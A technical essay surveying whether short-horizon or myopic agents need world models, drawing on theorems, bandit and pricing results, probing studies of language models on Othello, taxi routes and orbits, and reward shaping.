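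The general theorem concerns pairs of histories that end in the same observation. Suppose that some event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories has to bet the same way after both, so the more often it is right in one case, the more often it is wrong in the other. Its average failure rate on such a pair is at least

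2γ/(1 + 2γ).

In the example, γ is 0.1 and the bound is exactly one sixth. For a larger set of pairs and bets, the bound is this figure multiplied by the share of cases in which the memory confuses two histories that call for opposite bets. An agent with a low enough failure rate can't confuse many such histories. The events can be one step away, so this also applies to myopic agents.

The theorem shows that the agent's memory must keep certain histories apart, but not that the agent needs a world model. The memory could keep them apart by recording everything the agent has seen. A recording is not a set of predictions, although the agent needs some way to get from it to the right bet. Wentworth rules out recordings by requiring the regulator to remember as little as possible. In one corollary, Nayebi similarly assumes that agents keep only the distinctions their bets require. The corollary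 shows that two such agents whose failure rates approach zero must have equivalent memories, meaning that one memory is a relabelling of the other.

Nayebi's agents are also closer to forecasters than to robots. They only decide how to bet, while the environment carries out a prescribed sequence of actions. Since they are answering questions about the future, it isn't very surprising that they need information about it. The failed-lights example is a useful supplement because its robot chooses an ordinary action and still needs to know how likely it is to be stuck.

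Another corollary concerns agents that face several hidden "regimes", such as the two identical-looking warehouses. Such an agent must keep track of the current regime when the right bet depends on it. Nayebi compares the persistent variables that track regimes to "functional primitives of emotion", because they would influence behaviour across many tasks. In the warehouse example, though, the variable is a single bit that records what was on the sign, and the proof doesn't require anything more like an emotion.

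Hidden states also make an agent's predictions harder to recover. Lotteries reveal what the agent would predict after one particular history, so an observer has to compare many histories to learn how the predictions change. Nayebi solves this for environments in which a finite set of predictions determines all the others by linear rules. There, lotteries on those predictions, and on the same predictions one step later, are enough to recover the rules.

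The resets that Goyal and Yadav allow are another way to compare histories, but the same sequence of random events rarely recurs. A sequence of 20 observations, each with two equally likely outcomes, will recur about once in a million attempts. Goyal and Yadav proved that the observer can instead use histories that lead to almost the same belief state. This adds only a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. The observer recovers a model of the agent's future observations, which may not determine the hidden states behind them.

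### A greedy rule that needs only an ordering

Some agents can choose the best next action without knowing the transition probabilities, even when the state is hidden from them. *On Myopic Sensing for Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access* (Zhao, Krishnamachari and Liu, 2007) studies a radio user who looks for a free channel among several. In each time slot, every channel is either good or bad, and the user can check only one. If that channel is good, the user transmits and earns a reward of 1.

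A good channel stays good with probability p₁₁, and a bad one turns good with probability p₀₁. These probabilities are the same for every channel, and the channels change independently of one another and of what the user does. A myopic user checks the channel that is most likely to be good. If ω is the current probability that a channel is good, its probability in the next slot is

- p₁₁ if the user has just found it good;
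- p₀₁ if the user has just found it bad;
- p₀₁ + ω(p₁₁ − p₀₁) if the user didn't check it.

As Zhao and colleagues point out, a greedy user would in general need the transition probabilities to keep these figures up to date. In this problem, however, the user needs only the *ranking* of the channels. Suppose p₁₁ is larger than p₀₁, so that good channels tend to stay good. The formula for unchecked channels then preserves their order, because a higher ω always gives a higher result. A channel the user has just checked moves to the top of the ranking if it was good and to the bottom if it was bad, because no channel can be more likely to be good than p₁₁ or less likely than p₀₁. The greedy user therefore stays on a channel while it is good and, when it turns bad, moves to the next in a fixed circular order.

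The table compares two radio environments. In the first, p₁₁ is 0.8 and p₀₁ is 0.2. In the second, p₁₁ is 0.55 and p₀₁ is 0.45. The three channels start with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

| What the user has found | Channels 1, 2, 3 (first environment) | Channels 1, 2, 3 (second environment) | Check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 | Channel 1 |
| Channel 1 bad | 0.20, 0.50, 0.44 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.49 | Channel 2 |
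| Then channel 2 bad | 0.32, 0.20, 0.464 | 0.495, 0.45, 0.499 | Channel 3 |

If p₁₁ is smaller than p₀₁, the user instead stays on a bad channel, because it is likely to improve, and leaves a good one. The circular order also reverses in every slot. The user therefore has to know which probability is larger and how the channels rank at the start, but not the probabilities' values. The user is most likely to misjudge which is larger when the two are nearly equal, and then the choice of channel matters little.

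This greedy rule can also be the best one in the long run. Zhao and colleagues proved that it maximises total reward with two channels. *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-Channel Opportunistic Access* (2008) extended the proof to any number of channels, provided p₁₁ is at least as large as p₀₁. When p₁₁ is smaller, the rule can be suboptimal with more than two channels, but Zhao and colleagues report that the known cases are rare and lose very little reward. So even a user with a long horizon may need only an ordering of the channels. This is compatible with Theorem 1, because the user pursues a single objective rather than a wide range of goals.

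The result depends heavily on the channels being alike. Suppose the user has just found channel 1 bad, with a 0.3 chance of turning good, and hasn't checked channel 2 for a long time. If channel 2 stays good with probability 0.4 and recovers with probability 0.1, it is good only 14% of the time, so the user should stay on channel 1. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, it is good 67% of the time, and the user should switch. In both cases, a good channel is more likely than a bad one to be good at the next step, so knowing that ordering is no longer enough to choose between the channels.

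The rule would also fail if the user had an option with known odds. Suppose the user in the last row of the table could switch to a backup channel that is good 48% of the time. The backup would be the better choice in the first environment, where channel 3 has only a 46.4% chance of being good, but channel 3 would be better in the second, where its chance is 49.9%. The user would therefore have to know the sizes of the transition probabilities even for a one-step choice.

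## What models trained on one-step prediction learn about their world

Language models offer a practical test of these arguments because developers first train them on a one-step task. The model reads some text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Its loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a higher probability means a lower loss. The training text is fixed in advance, so a prediction can't influence which tokens appear later.

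Suppose a model is trained to predict the next entry in a log from warehouse A that lists each state and action in turn. The model has to give probabilities, so a table of best actions is no use. After "aisle, left", the best prediction is 0.60 for the shelf, 0.20 for the dock and 0.20 for getting stuck, which gives an average loss of 0.95 (using natural logarithms). Predicting warehouse B's probabilities instead would give 2.73. This one-step objective requires a world model because the true probabilities give a lower average loss than any other prediction. An ideal predictor's outputs are therefore the transition function, at least for the states and actions in the log.

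A predictor that is nearly ideal on average might still lack a world model. If its loss after "aisle, left" is within 0.02 of the best possible, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that none of its next-token probabilities there is off by more than 0.1. But if "aisle, left" precedes only one token in a thousand, using warehouse B's probabilities there adds less than 0.002 to the average loss, so training does little to correct errors in rare situations.

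### When the text has a hidden source

Most text doesn't list the states of the world that produced it, so a good predictor has to infer them. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a source that repeatedly produces a 0, a 1 and then a random binary digit. A reader who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees "01" knows that the next digit is random. After "10", the reader can't tell whether the 0 was the random digit or the start of a new cycle. After either pair, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

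If the next digit is 0, however, the digit after it depends on which pair came first. It must be 0 after "010" and 1 after "100". A predictor that treated "01" and "10" as equivalent would predict the next digit just as well but do worse on the one after it. The best predictor therefore has to distinguish any two pasts that imply different futures, even if they imply the same prediction for the next token.

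Recurrent networks carry a limited memory from one token to the next. For them to predict each next token as well as possible, that memory must therefore retain everything in the past that helps to predict the entire future. Most language models are transformers, which can look back at earlier tokens and might compute the hidden state anew each time. So Shai and colleagues tested what transformers store.

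"Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream" reports experiments on small transformers trained on artificial sources with three to five hidden states. It tested whether a linear function could read the correct belief state, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, from a network's internal activity. For one source, the possible belief states form a fractal, and a two-dimensional projection of the network's activity reproduced it. Another source had 36 belief states, many of which implied the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the network's internal states matched the distances between these belief states well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but matched the differences between next-token probabilities poorly (0.31). They would have matched those differences if the network had kept only what it needed to predict the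 next token.

The networks thus learned about the more distant future from one-step training. They didn't have to store this information in this form, since a transformer built by hand solves the second task without a linear representation of the belief states. A belief state is also a map of states, not a transition function. Updating it correctly requires transition probabilities, as in the example of the failed lights, but Shai and colleagues did not test how the networks updated their belief states. The sources in the study also had no actions and at most three symbols.

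### How later tokens shape earlier computation

The training of a transformer is not strictly myopic, even though each loss covers one token. At every token the network computes a set of internal values, and at later tokens it can read them through a mechanism called *attention*. An error at token 9 may therefore be partly due to what the network computed at token 3. Training corrects for this by calculating the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would change the loss. If θᵢ stands for the weights as used at token i, and ℓⱼ for the loss at token j, the full gradient is

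Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with j greater than i reward computation at one token that helps with a later token. The network uses the same weights at every token, so a single update combines all these terms.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguished two ways this could matter. A network might do work that doesn't help with the current token but will help with later ones, which they call *pre-caching*. Or the work that helps most with the current token might also be useful later, which they call *breadcrumbs*. To tell these apart, they trained some networks "myopically", leaving out the terms with j greater than i. These networks could still read earlier values, but training did not reward them for making those values useful later.

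In an artificial task, pre-caching greatly reduced the loss. At each step the network received a number x and a switch. If the switch was off, the right answer was x. If it was on, the answer was the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, which is much easier to find if the network has already computed each sine. The switch was on only 1% of the time, so about 90% of the sines would never be needed, but ordinary training still led the network to compute them. The network trained this way had a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

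On ordinary text, normal training did only slightly better than myopic training. A 124-million-parameter network with the GPT-2 architecture reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that could not read values computed at earlier positions reached only 5.33, so most of the benefit of reading them came from breadcrumbs, which are features computed for one prediction that also help with later ones. But the gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in tests on networks of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Current language models are far larger, so the GPT-2 result may greatly understate how much they prepare for later predictions.

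Pre-caching prepares the network for later predictions without steering the text toward content that is easier to predict. The training text is fixed, so training does not reward predictions that would steer it.

### From board positions to a street map

Board games let researchers compare what a network stores with a known world. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, in which each new disc must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

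The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, which the list of moves doesn't give directly. The best probe could still read the contents of each square from the network's activity with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. The researchers then altered the activity so that the probe read one disc differently, and checked whether the network now predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its new predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 if it had kept its original predictions. So the network used its stored map of the board to predict moves. These probes were nonlinear, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that linear ones work if they classify discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

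*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as "a representation or a mapping of a world", and the network's map of the board meets that definition. The map alone is not a transition function, which would compute the next board from the current board and a move. An observer could learn what a move does by feeding it to the network and reading the map again, but these experiments don't show whether the network computes each board from the previous one or from the whole list of moves.

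A network can seemingly predict the next token accurately and still have a very poor model of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each route gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "N" and "NE". The networks' top predictions for the next turn were legal almost 100% of the time. But when the researchers tried to reconstruct a map from the routes that one network produced, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

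They had proved that a model must have recovered the rules of such a world if it correctly identifies every legal next token after every possible sequence. Being nearly right guarantees much less. In their example, a program picks columns at random on a Connect Four board with 1,000 rows, where play continues until every column is full. It makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

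*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the inside of the same taxi networks and came to a different conclusion about the one trained on random walks, which had an accurate map. When the researchers inserted the internal signal for an intersection and then fed the network a move, the signal for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of the streets they tested. Probes also predicted the next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections left out of the probes' training. Because each street determines where a move from a given intersection leads, the researchers had recovered a transition function as well as a map of states.

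The network's mistakes came mainly from losing track of the current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. Late in a long route, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection can become so weak that a similar pattern overwhelms it, and the network then suggests a turn that is legal at a different intersection. Training rarely covered this situation, because the training routes started only nine moves from their destination, compared with a median of 32 moves in the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout, the share of routes with no illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The original study had inferred from the bad routes that the network's map was bad, but the map was better than the routes suggested, a possibility Richens and colleagues had conceded.

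The other two networks, however, really did have poor maps. This table combines results from both studies.

| Routes used for training | Legal next turn | Intersections reliably identified | Street connections recovered by probes | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | About 100% | 12.7% | 23.5% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | About 100% | 17.1% | 12.2% | 3% |
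| Random walks | About 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% | 100% |

All three networks had the same one-step objective, so the objective alone didn't determine whether a network learned a world model. Beckmann and colleagues think the training data mattered most. Shortest paths leave out most of the unusual routes through a city, so a network trained on them can be wrong about those routes without raising its loss. But the amount of data also differed, with 91 million random walks, 31 million varied shortest paths and only 2.9 million ordinary ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

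Results for Othello are similarly mixed. Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks treated different openings that lead to the same board as equivalent. A network trained on 20 million random games did well, but one trained on roughly 112,000 tournament games failed for most pairs of openings.

Changing the training objective can also help. Beckmann and colleagues trained two smaller networks on random walks, one to predict only the next token and the other to predict its own next internal state as well. Probes recovered 81.9% of the street connections from the first network and 94.8% from the second. Both produced legal routes about 97% of the time, so the better map made little difference to their behaviour.

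### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also predict well without being able to apply what it has learned to a new task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving trained networks a little data on a new task and studying how they generalised.

Othello networks retrained to output the whole board often produced boards that contained mistakes but still allowed the right set of next moves. A next-move objective would explain this, since it gives little immediate reward for distinguishing two boards with the same legal moves. The taxi network similarly stored intersections with the same legal turns close together. Its map was still accurate, and the grouping even protected the network from errors, because confusing two intersections with the same exits doesn't cause an illegal turn.

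Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems, and it predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then retrained it to output the force of gravity on each planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. They searched for a formula that fitted its answers and found a different, nonsensical one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

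This result shows that a one-step objective can fail to produce a general physical law, but it doesn't show that the objective failed to produce a transition function. A planet takes no actions, so its transition function only gives where it will be next and how fast it will be moving. The network predicted the positions very well, but it lacked an explanation compact enough to apply to questions about force.

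*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the earlier study represented positions. That study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which made distances, and therefore forces, hard to compute. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

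The network then learned one of two methods, depending on how many past positions it received. With the last 100, its activity encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse closely (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Two positions are enough to calculate the next one from the force, but a longer record lets the network fit the whole curve and continue it.

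Both networks had the same one-step objective, so they differed because of the length of their memory rather than their horizon. The network that fitted ellipses also predicted more accurately, because its method coped better with noise, so better prediction did not favour Newton's explanation. Liu and colleagues simplified the original problem by using the same central mass in every orbit, which made the force depend only on the planet's position. Their fix might not be enough when masses vary.

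### Planning a rhyme before writing the line

Language models can also prepare for text they have yet to write. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

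These features affected the whole line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit" instead. When the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time, usually in a sentence that led naturally to it.

A one-step objective can reward a model for choosing a rhyme in advance because human poets often choose a rhyme before they finish a line. The poet's intended ending is then a hidden state of the process that produced the text, and inferring it helps the model predict every word before it. This explanation is an inference from the argument about hidden states, and the rhyme study did not test it. When the model writes a poem itself, the same computation works as a plan.

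Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some. Haiku's planning also may not come from next-token prediction alone, because developers usually give models released as products further training that rewards whole responses. *What's the Plan?* (2026) used simpler methods and found that changing the internal activity of many language models can redirect their rhymes or their answers to questions. It also points out that rhyming takes only limited planning, since much simpler programs have managed it. A representation of the word that will end a line is not a world model in the theorems' sense, because it concerns the model's own output rather than the effects of actions in an environment.

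How far ahead a model predicts seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information a network's activity before each output carried about later tokens. On sequences generated from a grammar, this information faded after the next few tokens, but on long path-finding problems, where the right first step depends on the destination, it stayed comparatively high for much more distant tokens, even in networks trained only to predict the next token.

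## How short-horizon learners explore and where their foresight comes from

An agent that learns by acting sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its choices affect what it can learn, whereas a language model in training sees the same text whatever it predicts. Trying an unfamiliar action often reduces the agent's immediate reward and helps only by improving later choices. A myopic agent gives those later choices no weight, so it never gives up immediate reward to gain information.

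### How one failure can end the search

Suppose a robot chooses repeatedly between two actions. It knows that the first pays 0.45 on average. The second pays 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and it succeeds 70% of the time, but the robot has never tried it. The robot begins by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After s successes in n attempts, it should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

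(s + 1)/(n + 2).

A *greedy* robot always takes the action with the highest estimated immediate reward. Its estimate for the second action starts at 1/2, so it tries that action. The attempt has a 0.3 chance of failing, in which case the estimate drops to 1/3 and the robot goes back to the first action for good, because the first action's results can't change its estimate of the second. From then on it earns 0.45 per step on average instead of 0.70.

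The robot can give up on the better action even after an early success. One success followed by two failures gives an estimate of 2/5, which is also below 0.45. Over all possible sequences, the robot gives up on the better action about 41% of the time.

A robot that cared about later rewards might try again after one failure. The second attempt costs 0.117 in expected reward, the difference between 0.45 and 1/3. If it succeeds, the estimate rises to 1/2, and the robot can expect to gain 0.05 on every later step by sticking with the second action. With discount factor γ, this plan has a positive expected gain when

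(1/3) × 0.05 × γ/(1 − γ) > 0.117,

which is true for any γ above 0.875. At γ = 0 there is nothing on the left-hand side to offset the cost.

The designer can get a greedy robot to explore without changing its objective by giving it an optimistic starting estimate. If the robot began as though it had already seen eight successes and no failures, it would need at least 11 more failures than successes before giving up. The chance of that is below 1 in 10,000. But the robot would waste more time on actions that really are bad.

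Greedy learning therefore limits what a short-horizon learner knows about its environment, regardless of what its objective requires. An agent that tries every action many times can acquire a world model along the way, but the greedy robot may still estimate a probability of 1/3 for something that happens 70% of the time. Watching others doesn't always provide the missing knowledge. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* describes a set of two-action environments in which any learner restricted to recorded demonstrations must do worse than optimal in at least one, although a single informative trial would let it avoid any loss.

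### Sellers who stop learning

Economists have studied the same problem in pricing, where each price affects both revenue and what the seller learns about demand. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) analyses a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct, but not which. At price p, the chance of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best price is 0.78 on the first curve and 1.33 on the second.

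The two curves cross at a price of 1, where both give a 50% chance of a sale, so the seller can't learn which curve is correct by charging that price. But that price also maximises immediate profit for a seller who thinks the second curve has a 2/3 chance of being correct. A myopic seller with that belief keeps charging 1 and never finds out.

A seller with a different belief can drift into the same trap. Harrison and colleagues proved that, with straight-line demand curves like these, the seller's belief can approach 2/3 but never cross it. Suppose the seller starts at 1/2. If the second curve is correct, the belief should rise to 1, but it can't get past 2/3, so the seller never learns the truth. If the first curve is correct, the belief ends at either 0 or 2/3. The probabilities follow from the fact that a rational seller can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction, so the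 average final belief must equal the starting belief. If x is the chance of getting stuck when the first curve is correct,

½ = ½ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅔ × x,

which gives x = ½. Overall, the seller fails to learn the truth 75% of the time.

In simulations, the myopic seller's average loss after 500 customers equaled the ideal profit from about 27 of them, and it kept growing steadily. Charging a test price of 0.5 whenever the seller's belief came within 0.3 of the trap cut the loss to the profit from only about four customers out of 2,000. The modified seller still ignored the value of information, but its designers had identified the trap and added a rule to avoid it.

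Myopic sellers don't always need such a rule. When demand followed one of two S-shaped curves, Harrison and colleagues found that the myopic price jumped from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changed. The only uninformative price, 0.95, fell within that gap, so the seller never charged it and quickly learned which curve was correct.

### Why patience doesn't guarantee learning

A longer horizon makes exploration more worthwhile but does not guarantee that an agent learns the truth. As Harrison and colleagues explain, Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who maximised discounted profit over an unlimited future and found that even this seller might never learn the truth about demand, though the paper is sometimes cited for the failures of myopic sellers. In a *bandit problem*, an agent repeatedly chooses between several options, or "arms",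 with unknown payoffs. *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) explains that the optimal strategy eventually settles on one arm, which isn't necessarily the best.

With γ = 0.9, the robot should try the second action again after one failure, but give up if the first two attempts both fail. The better action has a 9% chance of failing both times, so a patient robot can also abandon it, though that takes more bad luck.

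Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, proved a much stronger result for agents that choose a number x and observe an outcome α + βx plus random noise. The agent has to learn both the intercept α and the slope β. In one of their examples, x is the effort that a firm shifts into an advertising campaign, at a cost of x²/2, and the outcome is its sales.

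Suppose α and β are both 10, but the firm believes that α is 26 and β is 8. It would then choose x = 8 and expect sales of 26 + 8 × 8 = 90. The true average at x = 8 is 10 + 10 × 8, which is also 90. The firm's beliefs are wrong, but its sales give it no evidence of this. It earns 58 on average, when it could earn 60 by choosing x = 10.

To discover the error, the firm would have to keep varying x. Each choice improves the precision of its slope estimate by roughly the square of the gap between that choice and the average of its past choices. If the gaps shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of choices so far, their squares have a finite sum, so some uncertainty about the slope always remains. The companion paper, *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* (2026), shows that this is why decision rules that respond smoothly to beliefs, including myopic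 ones, typically fail to learn the slope.

An agent that values information may still stop experimenting. Once its beliefs are fairly settled, a small experiment brings a small loss and an equally small benefit, and for any fixed γ below 1 the benefit eventually becomes too small to justify the variation that learning requires. Kaji and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, an optimal agent will never learn the slope exactly and knows this in advance. They conclude that myopia "is not the root cause" of this failure to learn. Their result assumes that the agent gets information only from its own choices, so outside data or natural variation in circumstances could change it.

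### When greedy choice is enough

A greedy agent can succeed if it learns enough about the other options from the one it chooses. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, found the exact condition for problems with a finite set of possible reward functions. They count a greedy agent as successful if its average loss per round, compared with always choosing the best option, tends to zero whatever data it starts with. This happens if and only if knowing the true average reward of any inferior option would be enough to show that it is inferior.

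The robot's problem doesn't meet this condition. Knowing that the first action's average reward is 0.45 doesn't rule out a world in which the second action's is lower. Slivkins and colleagues call such a world a *decoy*, and prove that whenever one exists, a greedy agent with a single initial sample of each action has some chance of choosing the inferior action forever. If the robot knew that the two averages added up to 1.15, there would be no decoy, because an average of 0.45 for the first action would imply 0.70 for the second. But then any reasonable learner would succeed. Even when a problem doesn't meet the condition, the chance of getting stuck can be very small, so a greedy agent may do well in practice.

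Greedy agents have a better chance in *contextual bandits*, the standard design for one-step decisions such as choosing an article for a website visitor or a treatment for a patient. In each round, the system observes some facts about the person (the context), chooses an option and sees the reward for that option alone. In the usual setting, the choice doesn't affect the distribution of the next person's context, so predicting that context wouldn't help the system choose. It only has to predict the reward for each option in each context.

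A contextual bandit can thus be very good at its task without a world model, partly because the bandit setting assumes that actions don't affect later contexts. If showing someone an article changes what they want to read tomorrow, that assumption is false, and the bandit ignores the change.

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) showed in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* how variation between people can take the place of deliberate exploration. Suppose each visitor has one feature x, equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and option i pays βᵢx on average. If the system estimates that β₁ is larger than β₂, it chooses option 1 for visitors with positive x and option 2 for the rest. If it estimates the opposite, it reverses these choices. Either way, each option goes to about half the visitors, so the system keeps learning about both and eventually corrects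 the ranking if it was wrong.

The general condition, *covariate diversity*, requires some λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[ X Xᵀ · 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0) ]

is at least λ₀. Here X is the context as a vector, and the indicator 1(·) keeps only the contexts for which Xᵀu is not negative. If u is the difference between the estimates for two options, these are the contexts in which the first option looks at least as good. The condition says that they still vary in every direction, however wrong the estimates are. In the one-feature example, λ₀ is 1/6.

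Bastani and colleagues prove that, with two options, linear payoffs and some standard technical assumptions, the greedy system's total loss over T rounds grows only in proportion to log T. No algorithm can achieve slower growth in this setting. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) similarly found that greedy choice almost matches the best possible rate when contexts are diverse enough.

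But adding a constant part to each option's payoff is enough to break the condition. A run of bad luck can then make one option look worse for every visitor, and the system will stop choosing it. The guarantee also doesn't extend to three or more options. Bastani and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that starts out greedy and switches to deliberate exploration if it isn't getting varied enough data about every option.

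They also cite a large test by other researchers, in which a greedy algorithm did better than a wide range of alternatives on more than 400 of 524 datasets. So not exploring deliberately is often harmless when each decision concerns a new person, but it is more dangerous when the agent faces the same situation repeatedly.

### How a one-step choice can be far-sighted

As mentioned earlier, an agent with a correct value function can act optimally by looking only one step ahead. To see why, let V(s) be the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy can obtain from state s. The total can be split into the first reward and everything after it:

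R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … = R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …).

The part in brackets is the total from the next state s′, and no policy can make its expected value larger than V(s′). A policy that starts with action a can therefore earn at most

E[ r + γV(s′) | s, a ],

and it earns exactly this if it acts optimally from then on. V(s) is the largest of these figures over all actions.

Suppose an agent always takes the action with the largest figure. After k steps, the discounted rewards it has collected plus γᵏV(sₖ) have an expected total of V(s), because each step leaves that expected total unchanged. As k grows, γᵏV(sₖ) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. The agent's expected total discounted reward is therefore V(s), the highest possible, although it never looks beyond the next state.

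The stored values don't have to be exact. If each is within ε of its true value, the agent can misjudge each action by at most γε, so a wrong choice loses at most 2γε. Over the whole run, the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 1.8.

### Putting the foresight into the reward

A designer can also give the same foresight to an agent with γ = 0 by changing its reward. Suppose a robot starts in the first square of a three-square corridor, where going left ends the run with a reward of 1. Going right takes it to the second square and then the third, where one more step right ends the run with a reward of 10. No other move gives a reward. With γ = 0.9, the true values of the three squares are 8.1, 9 and 10, so the robot should go right. But a myopic robot goes left, because that gives an immediate reward of 1 and going right gives 0.

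Suppose the designer adds an extra reward to every move from s to s′,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the *potential* Φ is any function of the state that is zero once the run has ended. This is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a way to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The discounted extra rewards over a whole run are

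(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every term except −Φ(s₀) cancels, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward (apart from rescaling the original) can make the agent learn a suboptimal policy in some environments.

For example, if the robot received a bonus of 4 for every step to the right, with γ = 0.9, it could earn 21.1 by walking back and forth between the first two squares forever, compared with 18.9 for going straight to the end. A potential prevents this because stepping back loses what stepping forward gained.

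The theorem assumes that the agent uses the same γ as the shaping formula. For a myopic agent, the extra reward does change which policy is best, and the change depends on Φ. The table shows the shaped reward for the robot's first move.

| Potential | Φ for the three squares | Left | Right | Myopic robot goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| True value | 8.1, 9, 10 | −7.1 | 0 | Right |
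| Progress made | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0.8 | Right |
| Minus the distance left | −3, −2, −1 | 4 | 1.2 | Left |

A robot with γ = 0.9 goes right in all four cases. The myopic robot goes right only if the potential contains the necessary information. If Φ is the true value function, the best action always has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so a myopic agent acts optimally in any environment. The rough count of progress happens to be good enough here. The distance-based potential fails because it makes ending the run on the left look like progress.

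When an agent's reward is shaped, its success at long tasks doesn't show that it has a long-term objective. The foresight may have come from whoever or whatever chose the potential function, such as a programmer, another learning system or a human overseer.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora showed that the designer can get the same effect in some standard learning algorithms by setting the agent's initial estimates instead. A learner that starts with action values based on the potential makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards. The greedy robot's optimistic starting estimate was a simple case of putting useful information into the initial values, though both learners in Wiewiora's result have a long-term objective.

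### Who learns the values, and who needs the model

An agent can learn a value function from its own experience without ever predicting a state. In *temporal-difference learning*, it adjusts its estimate after each step by a fraction of

r + γV(s′) − V(s).

This expression is the same as a shaped reward with V as the potential. If the corridor robot starts with all values at zero and makes each adjustment in full, it learns on its first trip to the right that the third square is worth 10. On the second trip it learns that the second square is worth 9, and on the third that the first is worth 8.1. Each update uses a single step, but information about the final reward moves back one square per trip.

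Learning a value function doesn't solve the problem of exploration, because the robot first has to make those trips. If it always took the action with the highest current estimate, it could find the reward of 1 on the left and never discover the 10.

Alternatively, a designer who has a transition function can calculate the values in advance and give the agent only the result. The agent may then not need a world model, although the designer did.

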